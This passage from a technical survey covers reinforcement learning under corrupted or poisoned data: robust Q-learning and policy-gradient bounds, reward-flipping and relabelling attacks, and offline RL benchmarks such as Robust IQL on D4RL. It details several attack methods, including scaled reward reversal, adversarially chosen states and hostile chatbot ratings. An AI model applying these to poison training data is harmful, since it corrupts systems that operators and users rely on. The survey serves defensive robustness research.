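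Bounded rewards rule out rare but very large true rewards. If the agent knows that every true reward lies between −1 and 1, it can clip each reported reward to that range, and a fraction ε of false reports then shifts the average by at most 2ε. Making corruption 100 times rarer reduces this error by a factor of 100, but it reduces the error for heavy-tailed rewards only by a factor of 10. The next-state values in BR-Async-Q are also bounded, so their error term contains ε_S rather than its square root.

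Rewards are easier still to estimate when they have no noise, meaning that a given state and action always earn the same reward. The median of the reported rewards is then exactly right as long as most of the reports are true. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, point out that reward corruption causes no lasting error in this case. The delivery robot's rewards have no noise.

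### What the theory proves optimal, and what it assumes

The same 2025 work on Q-learning proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order σ̄√ε/(1 − γ) when only rewards are corrupt. Its proposed algorithm, Robust Async-Q, updated the table at every step and had an error bound larger by a factor of 1/λ_min, which is 4,000 in a task with 4,000 equally common state-action pairs. This gap leaves open whether rarely visited states are more vulnerable.

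BR-Async-Q's √ε_R term matches the lower bound for reward corruption up to a constant. Rare states are no more vulnerable than common ones in this model, because the steps to corrupt are chosen at random, so the same share of reports is false in both. An adversary able to choose which steps to corrupt could direct every false report at the rarest state. Maity and Mitra give no matching lower bound for next-state corruption, so a better algorithm may exist.

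The theorem also requires that the states and actions fit in a finite table and that the policy collecting the data keep visiting all of them. The programmer has to know λ_min, limits on the mean and variance of the rewards, and the rate of reward corruption. Maity and Mitra note that an upper limit on the corruption rate is enough for Robust Async-Q, although the error bound is then correspondingly larger. A variant of that algorithm does not need the reward limits because it uses a threshold that grows over time.

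The least realistic assumption is that the starting state of each record is an independent random draw. A real agent starts each step where the last one ended. For reward corruption, Maity and Mitra deal with this by using only every τ-th record, with τ large enough to make the records nearly independent, which multiplies the sampling error by about √τ. For next-state corruption, independent draws make the problem harder than it is in a real run, where the next record would begin in the true next state and the agent could detect the false one by comparing them.

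### What the simulations tested

Maity and Mitra compared BR-Async-Q with ordinary Q-learning in a simulated grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. False rewards were −10⁶ or −10⁸, and most corruption rates lay between 0.1% and 2%. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while BR-Async-Q settled close to the correct values.

These results are weak evidence about the theorem. In the test that varied the batch length, the longest batches had 10,000 steps, an average of 2.5 visits to each of the 4,000 state-action pairs. Trimming can do almost nothing with two or three rewards, so the limit G probably prevented most of the damage. With δ = 0.05, the theorem would apply to this grid world only after about 700 million steps, but the longest run in that test had 500,000. Another simulation corrupted 20% of the reports, so its code must have used gentler cutoffs than the paper's.

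The next-state corruption was also mild, because the test drew false states from a uniform distribution instead of letting an adversary pick the worst one. At a corruption rate of 1%, uniform scrambling lowers the effective discount factor from 0.5 to 0.495, which hardly matters to an agent that looks about two steps ahead.

Maity and Mitra tested the earlier algorithms with more demanding rewards in three standard small tasks. They corrupted the most important reward in each task at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In CliffWalking, where falling off a cliff normally brings a penalty of 100 points, some falls instead brought a false reward of up to 100,000. In Taxi, some successful drop-offs brought a false penalty of up to a million. These false rewards made poor agents in CliffWalking look successful during training and improving agents in Taxi look bad, so Maity and Mitra stopped updating the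 Q-tables and scored the agents in environments without corruption. Ordinary Q-learning had learned poor policies, while the robust versions had learned policies closer to the best one.

### Robust estimates for a fixed policy

For TD learning, Maity and Mitra proposed Robust-TD, which replaces the trimmed mean with a median of means. It divides the rewards into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If the nine rewards of 1 and the one of 1,000 form five pairs, four pairs average 1 and the fifth averages 500.5, so the median is 1.

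Robust-TD handles only false rewards, but it is otherwise less restricted than BR-Async-Q. It accepts consecutive records, again by skipping most of them, and it describes each state by a few numerical features, so it doesn't need a table entry for every state. Its mean squared error has a lasting part of order ε, so the lasting error is of order √ε, the same as for BR-Async-Q. In one simulation, the true rewards lay between 0 and 5, and a false signal of 100,000 arrived on one step in a thousand, enough to add about 100 to the average reward. Ordinary TD learning ended far from the correct values, while Robust-TD settled near them.

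Both algorithms need to store many past rewards. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by limiting how strongly any single record can pull on the estimate. TD learning normally penalises the square of each error x. They use a smoothed Huber loss instead:

$$f_\tau(x) = \tau^2\left(\sqrt{1+(x/\tau)^2}-1\right)$$

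The pull of an error is the slope of this curve, and it never exceeds the threshold τ. With τ = 5, an error of 1 has a pull of 0.98 and an error of 1,000 has a pull of 5. The method processes one record at a time and adjusts τ as data accumulate. It also produces confidence intervals for the values, which neither BR-Async-Q nor Robust-TD does.

### When every label is false

All these methods rely on true reports outnumbering false ones. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) describe an attack that removes this majority. The attacker randomly relabels the states before training starts, then applies the same relabelling to every observation throughout training. If the relabelling swaps the lobby and the depot, every entry in the robot's log swaps them too. The log contains no outliers or contradictions, so it looks like an accurate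 record of a different building.

An agent could undo a relabelling it knew about, so the attack has to choose one at random. If all relabellings are equally likely, and all the buildings they could produce seemed equally plausible beforehand, the log gives the agent no information about which building is real. With three states there are six relabellings, so even an agent that knows how the attack works will guess wrong five times out of six. More data makes its estimate of the relabelled building more precise but doesn't improve these odds.

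Lu and colleagues use rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information survives a given amount of distortion, to calculate the minimum loss of reward from the chance of a wrong guess. In a three-state example with two equally likely sets of transition rules, the best compromise policy lost about 44% of the value an agent could have earned without the attack. The loss arises because the true labels return after training, and the agent's policy would work well if the relabelling stayed in place.

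The attack is "invincible" only if the agent has no other information about the true labels. In one test, Lu and colleagues relabelled three states but left the rewards unchanged. Those states give roughly 1, 2 and 3 points per step, so an agent with the reward table could have used the rewards to identify its true state.

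## Policy gradients when one episode in a hundred is poisoned

Some attackers control whole episodes. For example, a hostile chatbot user writes every prompt and gives every rating in a conversation. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies how well policy-gradient methods learn when such an attacker controls a fraction ε of the episodes.

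The adversary knows the task, the learning algorithm and everything that has happened so far. At each step it sees the agent's state and action and the environment's true response, and can then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any state. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most εK of the K episodes. It chooses those episodes itself and can wait for the agent to do something worth corrupting, whereas in the step-by-step contamination that Maity and Mitra study, the adversary can alter only randomly selected records.

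The model covers both false reports and real changes in the environment. In the proofs, a corrupted episode can yield any state-action pair with any return.

### Two tasks that look the same

Zhang and colleagues first proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. The proof uses two tasks in which the agent makes one choice per episode. Its action leads to either a good state, where every step earns 1, or a bad state, where every step earns 0, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches. The table shows the chance of reaching the good state when ε = 0.01.

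| Action | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |

Action 2 is better in task 1, and action 1 is better in task 2. The wrong choice lowers the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2. Since the good state is worth 1/(1 − γ), the loss is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.99, that is 0.5 out of about 50.

In task 1, the adversary takes about 2% of the episodes in which action 1 leads to the bad state and changes that state to the good one. This alters 1% of all episodes with action 1, so the action now seems to succeed 50.5% of the time. The records look exactly like those of task 2, so the agent can do no better than guess, however many episodes it collects.

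The adversary needs to change a fraction ε of the episodes on average, but by chance it sometimes needs to change more than its budget allows. Zhang and colleagues showed that the budget suffices at least half the time. When it does, the agent can only guess and is wrong half the time, so it fails with probability at least 1/4.

### Why natural policy gradient tolerates bounded lies

Natural policy gradient is a policy-gradient method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. In the version that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a list of numerical features φ(s, a) describes each state and action, and every Q-value is a weighted sum of the features. The algorithm repeats three steps:

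1. It runs the current policy for M episodes, each of which supplies a state-action pair and the return that followed.
2. It uses linear regression to find the weights w that best predict the returns from the features.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η w·φ(s, a)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

False data can reach the policy only through w. Let e_t be the mean squared error of the estimated Q-values in round t. The average loss over T rounds is then at most

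$$\frac{W}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|A|}{T}} \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{4|A|\,\kappa\,e_t}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

Here |A| is the number of actions and W is a limit on the size of the weights. κ measures how well the agent's starting states cover the states that the best policy visits, and it can be as low as 1 when coverage is good. More rounds shrink the first term, but corruption keeps the second above zero.

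If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a false return can't be much larger than a true one. Zhang and colleagues show that corrupting a fraction ε of the episodes then adds only order ε to e_t. An adversary could concentrate on a state-action pair that supplies 1% of the true episodes and add an equal number of false ones. Half the data for that pair would be false, but the pair has only 1% of the weight in e_t. The bound depends on the square root of e_t, so the loss is of order √ε.

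The algorithm doesn't need to know ε, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of features grows, but it is very loose. For a task small enough to represent in a table, the bound is √(|A|κε/(1 − γ)⁵), leaving out constants and logarithms. With two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 45, although no policy in such a task can lose more than 10. It drops below 10 only when ε is less than 0.05%. The theorem shows how the loss scales with ε, but it doesn't establish that an agent can tolerate 1% corruption.

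### Filtering out the gradients that pull hardest

If false rewards can be any size, a single one can ruin the regression. Filtered Policy Gradient therefore replaces ordinary regression with SEVER, a robust method published by other researchers in 2019. SEVER fits the regression to all the episodes and computes a gradient for each one, which measures how strongly and in what direction that episode would change the weights. It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each episode by the squared distance between its gradient and the average gradient along that direction.

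If the average score is low enough, SEVER accepts the fit. Otherwise it draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, discards every episode whose score reaches it, and fits the regression again.

Suppose 99 true episodes each pull with a strength of 1 and one false episode pulls with a strength of −64. The average pull is 0.35, so each true episode scores 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and the false one scores 64.35² ≈ 4,141. Any cutoff removes the false episode, but only a cutoff below 0.42 also removes the true ones, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. Real gradients vary much more than this, so the filter sometimes removes good data. On average, though, it removes at least as many false episodes as true ones.

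The guarantee is weaker than for bounded rewards. The noise in true rewards may now be unbounded, though its variance is limited, so some corrupted episodes can look like rare but genuine extremes. This raises the error e_t from order ε to order √ε, and the loss from order √ε to order ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.01, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.32, ignoring constants.

Both guarantees assume that the agent starts its episodes in a good variety of states. Zhang and colleagues also analysed an algorithm that explores on its own, assuming bounded corruption at a known rate ε. Its loss is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features, so it lacks the earlier protection against large feature sets.

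### The MuJoCo test

Zhang and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a close relative of natural policy gradient that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared ordinary TRPO with a filtered version on six simulated MuJoCo robots. In 1% of the episodes, the attacker reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by δ. Zhang and colleagues tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 against each algorithm and kept the most harmful value. Each result comes from three random seeds.

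TRPO learned well without an attack but failed completely on all six robots when attacked. The most harmful value of δ was always 64. On Humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO learned about as well as usual at δ = 1, 2 and 4. The filtered version matched clean TRPO with and without the attack, and it detected more of the false data as δ grew. In a separate demonstration with δ = 100, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards with TRPO but still learned to run forwards with the filtered version.

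Three runs are enough to show a collapse like TRPO's, but too few to show that the filter costs nothing.

The attack is also much simpler than the adversary in the theorems. It never changes a next state, and it becomes easier to detect as it becomes more harmful. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for smaller errors that score just below the cutoff. The tested filter also had an advantage. It takes an upper limit on ε as an input, which the version in the theorem does not need, and discards the most extreme 2ε of the time steps.

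### Why TRPO failed at δ = 64

Reversing and scaling the rewards changes an episode's contribution to the policy gradient from g to −δg. If 99 clean episodes all contribute g and one episode is flipped, the average is

$$\frac{99g-\delta g}{100} = \frac{99-\delta}{100}\,g$$

The average update turns negative only when δ exceeds 99. At δ = 100 it is −0.01g, which is barely negative but consistent with the robot running backwards. At δ = 64 it is still 0.35g, which should improve the policy, though more slowly, yet TRPO failed at that value.

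The settings listed in the paper's appendix suggest a cause for the failure, though the appendix itself gives none. Each update uses 25,000 time steps. HalfCheetah episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so a batch holds 25 of them. If each episode has a 1% chance of being poisoned, 78% of batches contain no poisoned episodes. When a batch contains one, that episode makes up 4% of it, and the average gradient is (24 − δ)/25 times g.

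| δ | Average over 100 episodes, one poisoned | Average over 25 episodes, one poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 g | 0.92 g |
| 4 | 0.95 g | 0.80 g |
| 16 | 0.83 g | 0.32 g |
| 32 | 0.67 g | −0.32 g |
| 64 | 0.35 g | −1.60 g |
| 100 | −0.01 g | −3.04 g |

At δ = 64, a poisoned batch therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The numbers differ for robots that can fall over, because a fall ends the episode, so each batch contains many more short episodes.

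This is probably only part of the explanation. TRPO rescales every update to keep the policy change within the same limit, so a poisoned batch can undo roughly one normal update, however large δ is. With 78% of updates going forwards and 22% going backwards, the robot should still learn at a bit more than half its usual speed.

The value network could cause more lasting damage. TRPO uses its predicted returns to measure whether an episode went better or worse than expected. Because the network trains on the same batches, one batch with huge negative returns could make its predictions wrong for many clean batches afterward. TRPO also checks each proposed update against the batch that produced it, so a harmful update from a poisoned batch would pass the check.

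The filtered version uses filtered data for the gradient, the value network and the check, so the experiment can't show which of these kept it from failing. Filtering the data for one of them at a time would test each one's effect.

### Rare failures as noise

Rare bad data can also disrupt learning without reversing the average gradient. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) analyses a task with one correct action and many wrong ones. When an action that the policy has nearly abandoned appears in the data and fails, an ordinary policy gradient makes a full-sized update against it. Part of that update raises the probability of the correct action, and the rest only moves probability among the wrong ones. This second part tends to cancel out over many batches, but it can dominate the update from a single batch.

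Osband's method multiplies each update by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U\ell}}$$

Here U is the advantage, or how much better the result was than expected, and ℓ is the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the action's probability under the current policy. For an action with a probability of 0.001, the weight is 0.03 if U = −0.5 and 0.97 if U = 0.5, so the agent learns from surprising successes but mostly ignores surprising failures.

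Osband tested this on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which had to output a sequence of ten symbols in reverse. In one test, a coin flip replaced the reward in 1% of episodes. In another, a software bug produced a sequence of zeros in 0.3% of episodes. The error of PPO and two other policy-gradient methods stayed high in both tests, and above 10% in the test with the bug. The weighted method reached a much lower error. However, it also did better with bugs in 1% of episodes than the other methods did with no bugs, so part of its lead comes from learning faster in general.

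If a false reward makes a rare bad action look successful, the update gets nearly full weight. Osband calls this weakness of the weighting "false delight". These tests only used rewards between −1 and 1, so they don't show how the method would perform under an attack at δ = 64.

### Flipping rewards with a fixed probability

Agents can fail before the average reward turns negative even when the false rewards are no larger than the true ones. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, placed an agent in a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, where the only rewards were 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for reaching a goal. Each time the agent reached a goal, an attacker reversed the sign of the reward with probability p. The agent used SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. They averaged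 the results over 50 maps and ten runs.

The average reward for a goal worth r is (1 − 2p)r, which stays positive until p reaches 0.5. Even so, attacks at p = 0.3 badly damaged agents that had already learned a route and explored at a fixed rate. Above p = 0.4, all of these agents lost the route they had learned.

A few flipped rewards in a row can cause this. With the step size of 0.125 used in the tests, each flipped reward from a goal worth 1 changes the estimate Q to 0.875Q − 0.125. At p = 0.3 the estimate hovers around 0.4, and three consecutive flips take it to 0.23, then 0.07, then −0.06. The agent now rates the goal below wandering around for no reward, so it stops going there and the estimate stays low. Majadas and colleagues likewise found that consecutive attacks did the most harm. At p = 0.7 the attacker needed fewer than 400 flips to ruin the policies, and about half as many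 when it flipped every goal reward.

Agents did better when they began by acting randomly and gradually explored less over 5,000 episodes. They withstood flip rates below 0.3 from the start of training, probably because they kept visiting the goals while their estimates were still poor.

The size of the false rewards explains much of the difference between tolerating nearly 30% corruption here and collapsing at 1% in the MuJoCo test. If a fraction ε of the rewards is multiplied by −δ, the average reward changes sign at ε = 1/(1 + δ), which is 50% for plain flips (δ = 1) and 1.5% for δ = 64.

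Policy gradients were also fairly resilient in other tests with modest corruption. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) studies several agents that share their gradients, some of them malicious. On simple tasks such as Cartpole, plain averaging often withstood malicious agents that randomly flipped the signs of their rewards. In a harder attack, the malicious agents could send any gradient, and they chose ones that brought the average close to zero. With three malicious agents out of 13, each needs to send a reversed gradient only 3.3 times as large as an honest one to do this.

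*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes PPO as a baseline against attackers with a limited budget. In a simulated 3D environment, PPO's average reward was 123.5 without an attack and between 84 and 118 with one. The decline is gradual, as the theory of bounded corruption predicts.

### The gap between the bounds

Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order ε, but their own algorithms guarantee only order √ε or ε^(1/4). This gap is large, and they listed the best achievable rate as an open question.

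*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) answered part of this question eight months later. For tasks that fit in a table, its algorithm has regret of order √T + C over T episodes, where C is the total amount of corruption. If an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the episodes by a bounded amount, C is proportional to εT, and the average regret per episode approaches order ε as T grows. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave an earlier tabular algorithm whose regret has a term of order C² instead of C. That guarantee is useful only if C stays below √T, which allows corruption in about 1% of 10,000 episodes but only 0.1% of a million.

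Wei and colleagues don't need to know C. They run several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and drop any that perform worse than they should at that amount.

When the agent describes states by features instead of using a table, the efficient algorithm achieves only √ε. Another algorithm reaches order ε but requires too much computation to be practical. A small example shows why ordinary regression falls short. In each round, the agent picks +x or −x and earns the number it picks, so +x is always right. In the first 100 rounds, x is 1 and an adversary reverses the rewards. In the next 9,900 rounds, x is 0.1 and the rewards are true.

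Regression weights each record by x², so each true record has a hundredth of the weight of a false one. The agent needs 10,000 true records to outweigh the 100 false ones, and it chooses wrongly for nearly the whole run. Corruption in 1% of the rounds reduces its reward by about 0.2 per round, or 2√ε, where ε is the fraction of rounds corrupted.

The adversary in this work is weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues studied. It must choose how to corrupt an episode before the episode begins, and the amount of corruption is bounded. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) extends the additive C to an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, and proves a lower bound that also grows in proportion to C. Algorithms quite different from policy gradients can therefore achieve order ε in a range of tasks with bounded corruption.

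When rewards are unbounded, no algorithm can guarantee an error of order ε, because the √ε lower bound that Maity and Mitra proved for Q-values also applies to choosing a policy. Their proof uses two tasks that the agent can't tell apart, each with a single action, which earns 0.025 on average in one task and −0.025 in the other. If we add a second action that always earns 0 to both tasks, the agent can't tell which action is better, and the wrong choice earns 0.025 less on average, five times the ε/2 from the two-task proof above. Zhang and colleagues allow the same heavy-tailed rewards, so the remaining gap for Filtered Policy Gradient is between √ε and ε^(1/4).

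A different way of organising the data removes the lasting error. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, consider N agents that learn the same task and send summaries of their data to a central server. A fraction ε of the agents, less than half, can send anything. Each honest agent gathers T records and sends an estimate of the Q targets, and the server combines the estimates with a trimmed mean. The final error is of order

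$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}}$$

if one leaves out logarithms and the factors that depend on the task. The honest estimates move closer together as T grows, so a false estimate has to lie closer to the truth to survive the trimming. Maity and Mitra also proved that no algorithm can avoid an error of order ε/√T.

If one of 100 delivery robots is hacked, the corruption term is about a tenth of the sampling error, ignoring constants. The method works because the server knows which robot sent each summary, so an attacker who could insert one false episode in a hundred into every robot's log would get around it.

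## Recorded datasets with corrupted transitions

An offline agent with a single log cannot check it against other robots' reports. Yang and colleagues tested how much false data such agents tolerate. They altered recorded data from simulated robots, trained agents on the altered data and scored the agents in a clean simulator. Several later studies reuse this protocol.

### Altering 30% of the records

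The records come from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The main tests use its "medium-replay" data for the MuJoCo robots HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. An agent produced these data while it was learning, so they mix poor and competent behaviour.

For each test, Yang and colleagues drew 30% of the transitions at random and altered one element of each:

$$\hat s = s + u\,\mathrm{std}(s), \qquad \hat a = a + u\,\mathrm{std}(a), \qquad \hat s' = s' + u\,\mathrm{std}(s'), \qquad \hat r \sim U[-30m,\,30m]$$

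Each component of u comes from a uniform distribution between −m and m. The main tests use m = 1, so a typical error is 0.58 standard deviations. The false reward doesn't depend on the true one.

The adversarial attacks on states and actions work like the one on next states. They use a hundred steps of gradient descent to find the false value, within m standard deviations of the true value, that an agent trained on clean data rates lowest. An altered action is therefore a bad one, but the record still pairs it with the reward and next state that the real action produced, so it looks like a success.

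The adversarial attack on rewards replaces r with −mr. At m = 1 this flips the sign, which is usually a much smaller change than a random draw between −30 and 30. EDAC, one of the tested algorithms, averaged 39.6 under the adversarial rewards and 15.2 under the random ones, so the adversarial attack isn't always more harmful than the random one in these tests.

These scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Each result is an average over four seeds, with each trained agent tested on ten clean episodes.

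### Which algorithms failed

Plain imitation (behaviour cloning) learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. EDAC and MSG train an ensemble of Q-networks and use a deliberately low estimate where the networks disagree, which discourages actions that the data don't cover. CQL lowers the Q-values of such actions directly. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and SQL imitate the recorded actions but give more weight to those that turned out well.

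The table averages the three robots' scores under random corruption. Its last row is a modified IQL that Yang and colleagues propose.

| Algorithm | False states | False actions | False rewards | False next states | Average loss against clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 61.5% |
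| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 45.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 17.0% |

The scores of EDAC and MSG fell sharply, and on Walker2d a 10% corruption rate in states, rewards or next states was enough to cause this. But EDAC had the best score when actions were corrupted, so pessimism is fragile only against some errors. IQL was more robust except when next states were corrupted, in which case it scored 36.7 on HalfCheetah, 17.7 on Walker2d and 1.3 on Hopper.

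The 0.4% drop for plain imitation overstates its robustness. Two of the four attacks can't affect it, because its loss function contains neither the reward nor the next state. Random errors in the actions mostly cancel when the network fits an average, but adversarial errors don't, and they cut its score from 25.7 to 11.6. Imitation also scores only about 24 on clean data, because it copies clumsy behavior as faithfully as good behavior, so its score has little room to fall. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze, plain imitation scored zero in all 16 corrupted settings, while IQL averaged 19.4 and Robust IQL 34.5.

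### How implicit Q-learning limits the damage

IQL learns a value V(s) for each state as well as Q-values. It fits V to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error,

$$L(x) = |\tau - \mathbf 1(x<0)|\,x^2, \qquad x = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.7, a V that is too low costs more than one that is too high, so V settles above the average recorded action and closer to the good ones. The Q target is r + γV(s′). Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, each with the weight exp(β(Q − V)).

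With β = 3, an action whose Q-value is 0.5 above V gets a weight of 4.5, and one 0.5 below gets 0.22. A false Q-value can therefore make the agent imitate the wrong records more strongly, but the policy still learns only from actions in the log. EDAC instead moves its policy towards whatever action has the highest estimated value, and with corrupt data that estimate may be high because of an error.

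Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing parts of IQL. In one version, they kept its value learning but trained the policy to follow the gradient of the Q-values instead of imitating the data. With 10% of each element altered, the score dropped to nearly zero, well below plain imitation. Removing the asymmetric loss lowered the score much less.

They also proved a bound on how much reward IQL loses by learning from the corrupted dataset instead of the clean one:

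$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{e_1}+\sqrt{e_2}\right) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

N is the number of records, R_max is the largest reward, and M measures how well the data cover the situations that arise under the learned policies. The imitation errors e₁ and e₂ normally shrink with more data. ζ is the corruption summed over all records. False rewards and next states add to ζ in proportion to the error they cause in the Q target, while false states and actions contribute only through a logarithm.

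Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL is robust as long as the total corruption ζ grows more slowly than the log length N. Their protocol doesn't meet that condition. It corrupts a fixed 30% of the records, so ζ grows roughly in proportion to N, and the last term doesn't shrink to zero as the log gets longer. If a fraction ε of the records have errors of limited size, the term is of order √ε, which matches an earlier guarantee for an offline form of value iteration with robust regression.

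The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and M = 1, no policy can lose more than 200, but the last term is below 200 only if ζ/N is below 0.0001. The proof assumes that IQL has found the correct V despite the corruption. This assumption probably fails when the next states are false, which would explain why IQL can score 1.3 on Hopper even though the theorem holds.

### Heavy-tailed Q targets

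To see what false next states do, Yang and colleagues took 2,048 Q targets from trained IQL agents and measured their kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1n\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to extreme values. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If half of 100 targets are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1, but changing one target to 10 and another to −10 raises it to about 23.

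False rewards barely changed the distribution of the Q targets, but false next states gave it heavy tails, with many more extreme values than a Gaussian has. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower scores.

False rewards drawn from −30 to 30 have little effect because the values being learned are much larger. With γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 3 points per step has a value of about 300, so a false reward changes the target by roughly a tenth at most. A false next state can do much more damage, because it may combine joint angles and speeds that never occur together in the data, and a neural network's output for such an input can be far off. The error then spreads to the Q-value, to V, and to the targets of other records. This is a plausible explanation of the results, but the experiment measured only the tails and the scores. In the eight-state example, by contrast, the random next states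 were real states with known values, so they only made the agent short-sighted.

IQL normally trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two estimates, which reduces the influence of uncertain records. With heavy-tailed targets, however, the lower estimate is repeatedly too low, and the values keep falling. IQL with a single Q-network did better with false next states but worse under most other types of corruption.

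IQL's weakness to false next states also depends on the dataset. On D4RL's "medium-expert" data, half of which come from an expert, IQL averaged 83.5 with false next states and 94.2 with false rewards. On the "medium-replay" data, it averaged 18.6 and 59.1, respectively.

### The repairs in Robust IQL

Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. The first is to rescale every measured quantity, using the mean and standard deviation of all states and next states combined. Researchers had found that this helped little on clean data, but it helped against all four kinds of corruption, probably because it keeps quantities with large numerical ranges from dominating.

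The second change replaces the squared error for Q-values with the Huber loss:

$$\ell_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta \\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Like the smoothed version for TD learning, it limits the influence of any one record on the estimate, here to 1. When discussing settings, Yang and colleagues describe a small δ as close to the squared error. The formula implies the opposite, so anyone reproducing the results should check how the code defines δ.

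They prove that the Huber loss recovers the correct targets from heavy-tailed data if the errors average zero and there are enough records. An adversary who always reports a next state with a low value violates the zero-average condition. The loss still limits how much each false record can shift the estimate, but it doesn't remove the bias.

The third change is a milder form of pessimism. Robust IQL trains three or five Q-networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates instead of the minimum. Suppose five networks estimate 90, 96, 100, 103 and 111. The minimum is 90, the 0.25 quantile is 96 and the 0.1 quantile is 92.4. The networks disagree more about corrupted records, so the quantile lowers the value estimates for those records more, and the imitation step gives them less weight.

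All three changes helped when the researchers altered 20% of each element, and the Huber loss helped most. When they altered one element at a time, the Huber loss helped mainly with false rewards and next states, and the quantiles mainly with false states and actions. Robust IQL averaged 60.0 against IQL's 43.6 under random corruption, and 56.2 against 33.1 under adversarial corruption. It took about 6% more computing time than IQL.

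Some of this lead may come from tuning. For each robot and type of attack, Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of δ, quantile and number of networks, while IQL kept the same settings throughout. An operator who has only a corrupted log may not know which element is false and has no clean simulator in which to compare the combinations.

### One false reading, two false records

In a continuous log, the next state (s′) of each record is also the state (s) of the record after it. The 30% protocol alters s and s′ independently, which breaks this match and makes the errors easy to catch.

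When only the next states are false, a program can compare each one with the state in the following record and, where they differ, replace it with that state. This doesn't work for the last record of an episode, which has no following record to compare with. The Hopper data contain 402,000 transitions in 2,041 episodes, so these last records make up about 0.5% of the total. If the file keeps its records in order, a few lines of code would undo almost all of the attack that left IQL with a score of 1.3.

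If both states and next states may be corrupted, a mismatch between one transition's next state and the following transition's state doesn't show which is wrong. But two independent errors almost never produce the same value, so matching pairs are almost certainly correct. If 20% of states and 20% of next states were corrupted, 64% of pairs would match.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study linked errors. They argue that altering elements separately shows which one is most vulnerable. They also note that programs load records into memory as separate sets of four elements, where a memory fault or an intruder could change one copy of a state and not the other. Such faults are possible, but a program could still compare the altered copy with the intact one.

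A faulty sensor, by contrast, corrupts the log before anyone splits it into transitions. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the lobby at the end of step 2, but its sensor reports the depot. The record of step 2 then ends in the depot and the record of step 3 begins there, so the two agree. To detect the error, a program would need a rule that going back from the depot can't lead to the corridor.

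*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this more realistic kind of corruption by altering 30% of the states in the stored trajectories. Each false state therefore appears in two transitions, and about half of all transitions contain at least one false state. The corruption size and the medium-replay datasets are the same as in the original protocol. The table shows results averaged over the three robots.

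| Algorithm | False states only | False next states only | Same false state in both records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 23.7 | 9.9 | 37.1 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 | 28.1 |
| Robust IQL | 39.4 | 57.6 | 22.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 51.1 | 42.1 |

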